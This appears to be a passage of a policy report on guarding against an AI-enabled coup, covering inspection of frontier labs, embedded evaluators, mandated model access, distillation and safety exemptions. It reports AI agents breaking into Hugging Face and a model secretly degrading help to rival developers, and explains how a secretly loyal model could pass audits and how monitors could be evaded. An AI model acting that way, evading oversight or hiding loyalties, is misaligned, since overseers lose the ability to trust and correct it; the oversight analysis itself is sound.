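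Some of this information would help terrorists or competitors, so Forethought proposes publishing redacted reports and giving the full versions to several trusted groups. These would include many of the project's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Auditors would check the reports and the redactions.

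A technically complete report can still tell its readers little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping its own separate policy.

Resident inspection puts outsiders inside the project, where they can see the work. Anthropic compares it to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*: a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas AI companies have so far invited in their own evaluators.

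Residents could also test whether the project's internal controls constrain its leaders. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, and dividing development among separate teams so that no single person can build a loyalty into a model. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, would try to get around both controls. Employees would have protected channels for reporting what they see, and AI systems would alert independent parties if anyone asked them for help with a coup.

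The last step is to give outsiders the power to halt a particular use of the AI. Forethought proposes that governments and AI companies write vetoes over especially dangerous projects into their contracts, and that regulation require approval before certain developments or deployments. It also wants governments to supervise weapons research and any automated factory that its owner could quickly convert to making weapons. Inspectors could then stop an executive's unlogged work on military drones while the company's cancer research continued. Officials might hesitate for weeks before shutting down a whole company, so they could probably use this narrower power much sooner.

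Inspectors can halt a use of AI only if someone has decided beforehand which uses are illegitimate. Forethought's proposed rules would bar AI systems from helping anyone break the law, get around a project's security or insert a secret loyalty. Forethought admits that such rules are hard to write, because some steps towards a coup are legal and an overcautious rule would slow ordinary work. A regulator would also need fines and court orders to enforce its power to halt a use.

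### What the law required in 2026

By late 2026 the United States required some reporting from AI developers but had no general power to halt a particular use of a model. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes further than the rules that existed when Forethought published its report, but the summaries need not name the people using a model or describe what they use it for.

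New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both with SB 53 as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and RAISE apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. That threshold exempts small firms, but it would also exempt a government-run project, which might have no revenue.

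As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to accept audits, but a developer planning to misuse its model could choose not to seek certification.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, have independent experts evaluate those models, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. These powers are designed for models on the European market, so a leading project that kept its best model for its own use might escape them.

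Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reports. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. He based the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they enter service. Testing AI models only before release would have the weakness METR had identified, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

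On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the results. The Accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. The monitoring targets models that have dangerous abilities or break into other systems. It might not detect an executive who gave a model lawful-looking instructions for a power grab.

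### Evaluators inside the companies

The most substantial access in 2026 came from company promises. On 12 September, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

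Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, in negotiations over the details, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

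Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Internal systems, and staff encouraged to talk to them as colleagues | No customer data or privileged legal material; model architecture only by exception |
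| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| OpenAI with METR | Snapshots and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers one run; a broader second study is not yet agreed |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |
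| OpenAI with Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

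OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than employees have. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same piece that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

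All four of OpenAI's assessments examine how its models behave during training and use. This helps detect a model that disobeys its developer, the urgent worry after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But exclusive access is dangerous even when the model obeys perfectly. An assessor could confirm that a model never subverts its instructions without knowing that three executives were instructing it to plan a coup. METR's broader access at Anthropic might reveal this, but only if somebody there considers looking for it part of METR's job.

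In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a law based on five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, and a slower pace of development generally. A legal duty would matter because a company that becomes the clear leader has less reason to keep a voluntary promise.

### What access revealed about the speed of research

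A separate METR investigation shows how oversight could provide facts for the other safeguards. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's data on training and computing capacity, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises these findings.

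A regulator that relied on public models would have had trouble seeing this acceleration. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have denied any general acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

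The measurement isn't precise enough to settle a legal dispute. It relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. If a law required weight-sharing at a threefold speed-up, Anthropic could cite the middle of METR's range and its opponents could cite the top.

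Outsiders also couldn't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weak one against showing it to regulators bound to secrecy. A law could require the company to give them the unredacted evidence.

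### How inspection deters covert use

Someone who plans to misuse a model has to worry about being caught. Suppose a few executives divert 1% of the project's computing capacity, as in Davidson's scenario. If inspectors draw 300 jobs at random from the logs, with each job's chance proportional to its size, they have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one diverted job (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Sampling a suspicious job is much easier than recognising it. If inspectors would recognise only one diverted job in ten, their chance of catching the plot falls to about 26%, and they would have to examine about 3,000 jobs to bring it back to 95%. These figures assume complete logs, which is why it matters to compare the logs with chip-hours. Inspectors also have to be quick, because at the pace Davidson imagines, a weekly review could come after seven months' worth of plotting.

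Even imperfect inspection might prevent many coup attempts if, as Davidson hopes, most people would be tempted only by an easy chance. Forethought gives the example of a leader who first considers a coup when a model without guardrails replies that seizing power would best serve his goals. He may never have that conversation if two colleagues have to approve each use of the model and an outsider reads the logs.

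Deterrence works less well against someone who is already powerful enough to ignore the consequences. It also does little to prevent open, legal conduct, such as a company buying up factories with its profits. In that case, inspectors mainly help by providing early evidence for imposing an access mandate.

### Where inspection could fail

The leading project might show inspectors an older model, or one with guardrails while executives use another without them. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce cover models that the company selects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three recent unreleased Anthropic models under codenames that the company had supplied. Inspectors who get their list of models from the developer need a way to check that it is complete, though METR's case doesn't suggest that Anthropic hid anything.

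Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people can detect tampering. Inspectors could also use fingerprints to check whether the model running in the data centre is the one they tested, provided they fingerprint the running model themselves. But staff constantly retrain models for research, and each change produces a new fingerprint, so inspectors would have to trace every version back to a logged training run. They would also need records of the computing done at every site the leader uses.

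Inspectors also face far more material than people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and another research group investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and said they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. It also reports that Greenblatt, who took part, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

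Better AI would help inspectors handle the volume of material, but the best AI might belong to the company under inspection. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead, nobody else will understand as well how to create or detect secret loyalties. An audit by the leader's own models would be unreliable, since those models might have the same secret loyalties they are checking for. Inspectors could plant known violations in the logs to see whether the leader's AI reports them, but a secretly loyal model could pass this test by reporting everything except what its master wants hidden.

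A rival's model avoids this problem while the race is as close as it was in June 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could have examined each other about equally well. At the gap reached in the earlier worked example, relying on a rival's model would be like using GPT-4 to inspect Claude Fable 5. Oversight therefore becomes less reliable as the lead grows, and depends partly on the other safeguards to keep a capable rival available.

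Capture is a more familiar danger. Companies currently choose their inspectors and can decline to invite a critic back. METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and computing credits that it also uses for research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its independence from company money is unusual and depends on donors, who committed around $71 million in six months, by METR's own account. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic says it wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. A stronger rule would have a regulator assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and rotate them regularly so that nobody's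 career depends on one company's goodwill.

### Who oversees the overseers

A government that takes over the choice of inspectors removes one danger, but its leader may use the inspectors to gain power. Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. If the inspectors all reported to the president, he would know what the leading project could do, which of its employees might object, and where its security was weak. If he could also halt particular uses of the AI, he could threaten to stop the company's work unless it gave his staff unmonitored access. The inspectors would then have helped him gain the exclusive access they were supposed to prevent.

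The 2026 arrangements mostly avoid this because private evaluators do the inspecting and the government has little part in it. But the companies still control the terms, and a legal duty strong enough to change that would have to give somebody public authority.

Forethought proposes dividing oversight among several bodies. It wants legislators from all major parties to receive the same information as executive officials. For a single national project, where the danger is greatest, it also recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments. As a precedent, it cites the Quebec Agreement, under which American, British and Canadian representatives sat on a joint committee overseeing the development of the atomic bomb.

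A law could divide oversight powers, as well as information, among several groups. The executive's inspectors, a legislative committee's inspectors and independent auditors could each have their own access to the logs, so none could conceal what the others had seen. Any of the three could halt the project for a few days, but a longer halt would need a court's approval. None would be allowed to direct the project's work or to use its models except for inspection, and the logs would record the inspectors' use too. Removing a senior inspector could require the legislature's consent.

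Outside oversight protects against a captured executive only if the overseers are willing to oppose it. A president whose party controls the legislature and who has appointed most of the judges may be overseen mainly by people loyal to him. Including opposition legislators helps, since they have a strong motive to expose him even when they lack the votes to stop him. Foreign inspectors would be even more independent, but a government is unlikely to give them access to its most important military technology.

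Adding overseers also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service would try harder if inspectors held a leading project's methods. The law can reduce this risk by giving each overseer only the information its task requires. Legislators need to know who is using the strongest model, for what purpose and with how much computing capacity. They don't need the training code, which a small technical team can examine on the project's premises, and no overseer needs to take away a copy of the weights.

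## Requiring the leader to sell access to its best models

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes that if an AI company uses a model internally, anyone should be able to buy access to it. The company could still build the best model in the world, but others could use it too. Inspections might reveal that one company has a far stronger model than anyone else, but they would not give others access to a model that strong.

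Cotra also considered keeping several companies at the same level. She is wary of this because a close race leaves less time to make models safe, and because a government would find it hard to keep the companies level. An access mandate would let one company stay ahead while spreading the use of its models.

### How a duty to sell would limit the lead

Cotra expects people to rely more and more on AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find security flaws before attackers do, and auditors may come to need it to spot fraud too fast and subtle for people to follow. A company that kept a far stronger model to itself could find flaws that nobody could find with other models. Under an access mandate, a bank or an army could search its own systems with the same model and repair the flaws first.

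Anthropic's tests give a small example of how a weaker model puts a defender at a disadvantage. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while the company's Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. An attacker with Mythos would have found about 150 more flaws than a defender with Opus. Anthropic ran this test itself on public vulnerabilities, so the difference on unknown flaws could be larger or smaller.

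Rivals could also use the leader's model in their own research. In the earlier example, company A automates its research three months before company B, speeds up tenfold, and is 37.5 index points ahead by the time B automates. If B could buy A's model from the first day and use it as freely as A does, both would speed up together and the gap would stay at 3.75 points.

A legal right to buy would also protect customers who displease the leader. Without one, a company whose model had no equal could threaten to cut off a newspaper that criticised it or a ministry that planned to regulate it, and the threat might work even if the company never carried it out.

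But the model would still run on computers that the leader controls or supervises. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and it promises to log human access to the data and not to train on it. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but a rival might hesitate to send its research plans to a competitor, and a government is unlikely to want to plan its defences against Anthropic on Anthropic's servers. By November 2026 Anthropic was testing a form of monitoring that leaves the records on the customer's systems. A mandate could give buyers a right to this kind of monitoring, or let them run the model through independent cloud companies.

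Equal access also offers no protection if the model secretly serves the company that made it. Cotra compares a government relying on such a model to one run by foreign double agents. She therefore pairs the access mandate with a second rule requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls to prevent a chief executive from secretly changing this.

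### Why companies might not sell their best models

AI companies have mostly sold access to their best models without being legally required to, because they need the money and their competitors are close behind. But a company with a big enough lead could sell a weaker model at a large markup and keep its best model to itself, using it to get further ahead. Customers would pay because even the weaker model would have no close competitor.

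Anthropic could have done this on a small scale in June 2026 by keeping Claude Fable 5 for its own staff instead of releasing it. It would still have been selling the top-ranked model, because its Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to Fable on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

It released Fable anyway, perhaps partly because of competition. When several companies have models of similar strength, any one of them can win customers by selling something better or cheaper than the others offer, so they are unlikely to all keep holding back their best models. They also need revenue eventually, because investors won't fund them forever.

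Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* differs on close races, arguing that a company with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model and build products that its competitors can't. It says a company with a long lead should sell the model at a high markup. Withholding the model would wreck the company's API income, which matters to a business about to go public. OpenAI's Sam Altman has disavowed the idea and says he wants to put the best AI "in everyone's hands".

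The two arguments differ on when a company would withhold its best model, partly because they assume different aims. A company that only wants profit may well sell its best model when nobody can match it, but one that also wants to stay ahead can withhold that model and still earn most of the profit from its second-best. Competition has mostly kept the best models on sale while leads have lasted weeks, but that is little reassurance about a leader that nobody can undercut.

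### Refusals to supply rivals

Even in a competitive market, companies have refused to sell to particular customers. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI, after finding that OpenAI's employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes both cases and notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing systems.

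The largest dispute began on 28 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. Two weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, had completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs.

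The cutoff would have done limited damage. OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* notes that users could have kept using the models by paying OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also promised to keep adding capacity for Claude in Cursor, which fits the argument about competition.

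OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the November deadline and reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, renamed Grok Build, offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the flagship Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models' outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

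SpaceX had a strong negotiating position because it could offer both its own models and Anthropic's. A small developer would have had much less to bargain with, especially if no other company's models matched the leader's. In all these cases, the customer was a rival, belonged to one or seemed about to be acquired by one. Companies sell to almost everyone, but the few customers they refuse are those whose access would do most to shrink the lead.

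The Cursor dispute also took 96 days to settle. Existing models stayed available throughout, but OpenAI had ruled out supplying new ones. In the example of companies A and B, 96 days is longer than A's whole lead. An access mandate would therefore have to make the leader keep supplying models, including new ones, while a regulator or court decides who is right.

### Which models, and how soon

Cotra's phrase "any model they use internally" is hard to apply because a developer produces many versions of a model during training, and its staff try out a lot of them. Covering them all would leave no loophole, but the company would have to sell half-finished models and maintain versions that hardly anyone wants. It would be more practical to cover any model that staff use for real work, or that takes up more than a set share of the company's inference compute. That share would have to be small.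 In Davidson's scenario the plotters use 1% of the project's computing capacity, so a threshold of 5% would miss them.

The law should also cover versions without guardrails and the tools that staff use with the model, since executives could otherwise keep a much more useful version for themselves. Selling products built on the model should not be enough to comply. Anthropic lets business customers outside its vetting programmes use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. This helps a company fix its software, but a rival could not use the scanner to run AI experiments.

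A waiting period between internal use and sale would give the company time to test the model and build filters. The faster models are improving, the further the delay would set buyers back. The table uses the same two companies and rates of progress as before: 15 index points a year normally, and 150 once research is automated. The last column assumes that B speeds up tenfold as soon as it can buy A's model.

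| Days from internal use to sale | Points by which buyers trail, ordinary pace | Points by which buyers trail, tenfold pace | Final gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 90 | 3.75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A delay of 90 days would be tolerable at the ordinary pace, but at the tenfold pace B would have automated its own research by then, and the mandate would be useless to it. Setting the limit in points rather than days may therefore be better. If the model on sale could never trail the internal one by more than two points, the leader would have about seven weeks to put a better model on sale at the ordinary pace and about five days at the tenfold pace.

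Five days is too short for serious testing, so the company would have to finish its tests before its own staff started using the model. Forethought recommends outside testing at that stage anyway. Testing this early would slow the leader's research, and a company might reasonably object that it would lose time to a foreign competitor that doesn't have to follow the same rule. But it would also slow an intelligence explosion when a few days matter most.

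### Which buyers, and on what terms

If the leader must sell to anyone, as Cotra proposes, no official can choose buyers for political ends, but criminals and hostile governments can also buy access. A law that covered only domestic buyers would still help stop a company from dominating its own country. However, it would give that country's whole economy access to the leader's best AI while leaving other countries without it.

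Anthropic opposes giving China equal access. In *2028* (2026), it argues that the United States and its allies should establish a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because a close race would make companies on both sides less careful. A government that agrees could extend the mandate to allies and keep its export controls on everyone else. This would spread power among more countries than a domestic mandate, but it would not reassure countries under those controls.

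Buyers would need the same quality of service as the leader's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode makes the models produce text up to 2.5 times as quickly. If only the company's researchers had it, they could get 30 days of the model's normal-speed work done in 12. The amount of text a model can consider at once also matters because, according to Anthropic, Fable's advantage over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

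The strictest rule would require the leader to sell access to every model setting its staff use. This would leave little room for secretly giving staff better access than customers, but engineers constantly try out faster and less reliable ways of running a model, and they would experiment less if they had to offer each one to customers. Exempting trials that last no more than a week or two would solve most of this problem.

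A right to buy access also helps rivals little if the leader has no capacity to spare. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge subscribers separately for it until it had enough capacity. The law could reserve part of the leader's inference compute for outsiders. If the leader can run a million copies of its model, the law reserves 30% of them, and one rival buys a tenth of that share, the rival has 30,000 copies and the leader has 700,000. Reserving more would narrow the gap, but it would take chips away from the leader's research and leave it with less to gain from building data centres.

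In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that countries without leading AI companies trade data centre capacity for access to models. A country would offer an American AI company a large data centre, perhaps a gigawatt built within one to two years, and the company would guarantee the country the same models as the American commercial market. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on sales abroad. No deal contained such a guarantee at the time of the interview. Leicht thought the United Arab Emirates had been in no position to ask for one, and that the talks over a Norwegian data centre had taken place before the need was so pressing.

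A guarantee of this kind gives foreign customers the same access as American customers, not the access the company's own staff have. When Leicht spoke, Fable was unavailable in every market, and he pointed out that this did not breach equal access. An access mandate would have to measure customers' access against the leader's internal use, or the leader could comply by selling nothing to anyone.

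### Whether buyers may build competing models

One of the main ways a mandate would shrink the lead is by letting rivals use the leader's model to develop their own, but this is also the use that companies most want to prevent. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less helpful with requests to develop other leading models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's examples, which include designing training systems and AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the company estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

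Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible. Fable now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely. The Batch's article made a similar complaint, comparing the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to use Windows to write competing software.

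One argument for the restriction is that developers spend billions on their models and would have less reason to do so if competitors could immediately use the results against them. Anthropic also argued that enforcing its terms through the model avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break them. The 0.03% of traffic is a tiny share of the business, but it probably includes much of the use that would help a rival keep up.

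When training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead held some skills that speed up AI research, such as improving model architectures, at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. If Anthropic's own researchers use the same limited models, the restriction slows AI research at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. If they have a version without the limits, it protects the company's lead. An access mandate would allow the first arrangement and forbid the second, but inspectors would have to find out which one the company had adopted.

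### How much a rival can learn through an API

As a compromise, lawmakers could try letting rivals use the model to do research but not train their own models on its outputs. Training on outputs, called distillation, requires a rival to collect answers to a large number of questions. The answers are most valuable when they include the model's reasoning, because the rival's model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

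A rival that trains its model on the leader's answers learns the skills it asked about, but it doesn't get the leader's weights, the training data or the methods that produced them. It also needs a fairly good model to start with and enough chips to train it further. If the leader has techniques for improving its next model, they may never appear in the current model's answers.

Distillation is cheap, however. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. Ten billion output tokens would cost a rival $400,000, not counting the charge for its questions. That is very little for a company that spends billions on training. Lower prices under a mandate would make distillation even cheaper, but developers already rely on catching distillers rather than pricing them out.

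Anthropic reports that the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. At that rate, a rival seeking ten billion tokens would get between 100 million and one billion. These percentages are self-reported and presumably cover only the distillers Anthropic noticed. Anthropic also stops API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's hidden reasoning.

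It is unclear how much distillation narrows a lead. In *2028*, Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the lead might grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped both distillation and the evasion of its chip controls. That would mean the two together shorten the lead by perhaps 6 to 18 months. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this is due to distillation alone, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

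Distillation would probably help a rival least during an intelligence explosion. If collecting the leader's answers and training on them took a month, even a perfect copy would be 1.25 points behind when it was finished if progress continued at its ordinary pace, and 12.5 points behind if progress were ten times faster. A rival that used the leader's model directly in its research would avoid this delay. The compromise would therefore preserve much of the benefit of a mandate when it matters most, while leaving the leader some reward for its work.

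A ban on distillation would be hard to enforce. Researchers use one model to write exercises for another, grade its answers and find its mistakes, all of which can teach the second model something. A regulator could start by banning only the bulk collection of answers for training. Leicht adds that followers who depend on distillation need the best models to stay on sale, and he doubts that the models will. Even if a mandate to sell access formally banned distillation, followers would probably have more to learn from than if the leader stopped selling.

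### Capabilities that may be too dangerous to sell

The most serious objection to Cotra's proposal is that some models could help buyers commit mass murder or bring down essential computer systems, so selling those models to anyone would be reckless. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in 2026 and restricted the release of its strongest models.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software, under Project Glasswing. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number at about 150. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public could buy Fable 5, which passes requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing's members received Mythos 5, the same model without the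 limits on hacking.

Access has widened since then, though the public still gets only Fable. Organisations working on security or life sciences can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. On 30 November, Anthropic opened the model to verified security teams in the American public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

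Engadget reports that OpenAI slowed the development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX then opened Astra to more developers and businesses. OpenAI also has GPT-6 Cyber, a model that Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes as able to find and exploit security flaws.

Giving defenders a head start can do a lot of good. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Anthropic chose who counted as a defender, and anyone it left out had to wait. The head start also has to end at some point for the mandate to work, and by December the full hacking abilities of Mythos had been restricted for about eight months.

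The leader can release a filtered version of its best model to everyone at once. Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than the version before it. Paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past all of them. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. Filters also can't easily distinguish attackers from defenders, because both ask how to break into the same system.

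Vetting avoids this problem by checking the buyer rather than the question, but each extra buyer gives outsiders another possible route to the model. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider misuse its account, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 78% per year (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The seller can watch for suspicious patterns and close the account, which it could not do if the outsider had stolen the weights.

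Selling vetted users access to the full model limits the leader's advantage more than selling everyone a filtered version, because the filter removes some of the abilities that make exclusive access dangerous. A mandate could require the leader to offer vetted users the full model while the public gets the filtered version. It could also give defenders a short head start when a new model is much better at hacking.

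The government can interrupt these arrangements too. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them, and later restored it. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that an American export control on Fable was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom. According to Wired, the administration alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. If an order like this stopped all sales but let the developer's own staff keep using the model, the government would create the exclusive access that a mandate is supposed to prevent.

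### How a safety exemption could swallow the rule

Fable's restrictions cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the development of leading AI models, areas that include many of the skills most useful for gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A leader that sold access only to a model like Fable could claim that the model worked normally in more than 95% of sessions, while keeping to itself most of the abilities the mandate was meant to spread.

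Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its filters with this in mind, and it has good safety reasons for most of them. But a leader with worse intentions could give the same reasons, and the regulator would struggle to prove it wrong because nobody outside the company would know the model as well.

Refusing all exemptions would solve the problem, but it would also force the leader to sell dangerous abilities. A better rule would tie limits on sale to limits on internal use. If the leader claims that a hacking ability is too dangerous for any outsider, its own staff should need an outside inspector's approval for each project that uses it. Exaggerating the danger would then slow the leader's own work. To let its staff use the ability freely, the leader would have to accept some outside buyers.

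The regulator, not the leader, should choose those buyers. It could require unfiltered access for several organisations that don't depend on the leader, such as a public security agency, a technical office that answers to the legislature, and at least two competing developers. The executive branch should not be the only recipient, since a head of state could then share exclusive access with the company. Competitors would especially need access to the models' AI research skills, and the regulator could inspect the competitors' security first.

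An exemption should name a specific ability and expire after perhaps 60 days unless the leader can show that the danger remains. At the tenfold pace, even 60 days amounts to 25 index points, so the chosen organisations should have access from the start and only the wider public should wait. The leader could still exclude most of these organisations by charging more than they can pay, so the mandate must also limit the price.

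## Setting a price for mandated access

A price limit has an effect only if it is below what the leader would otherwise charge, but if it is too low, the leader can't pay for its research. A regulator therefore first has to estimate what the leader would charge without a limit.

### What a leader without competitors would charge

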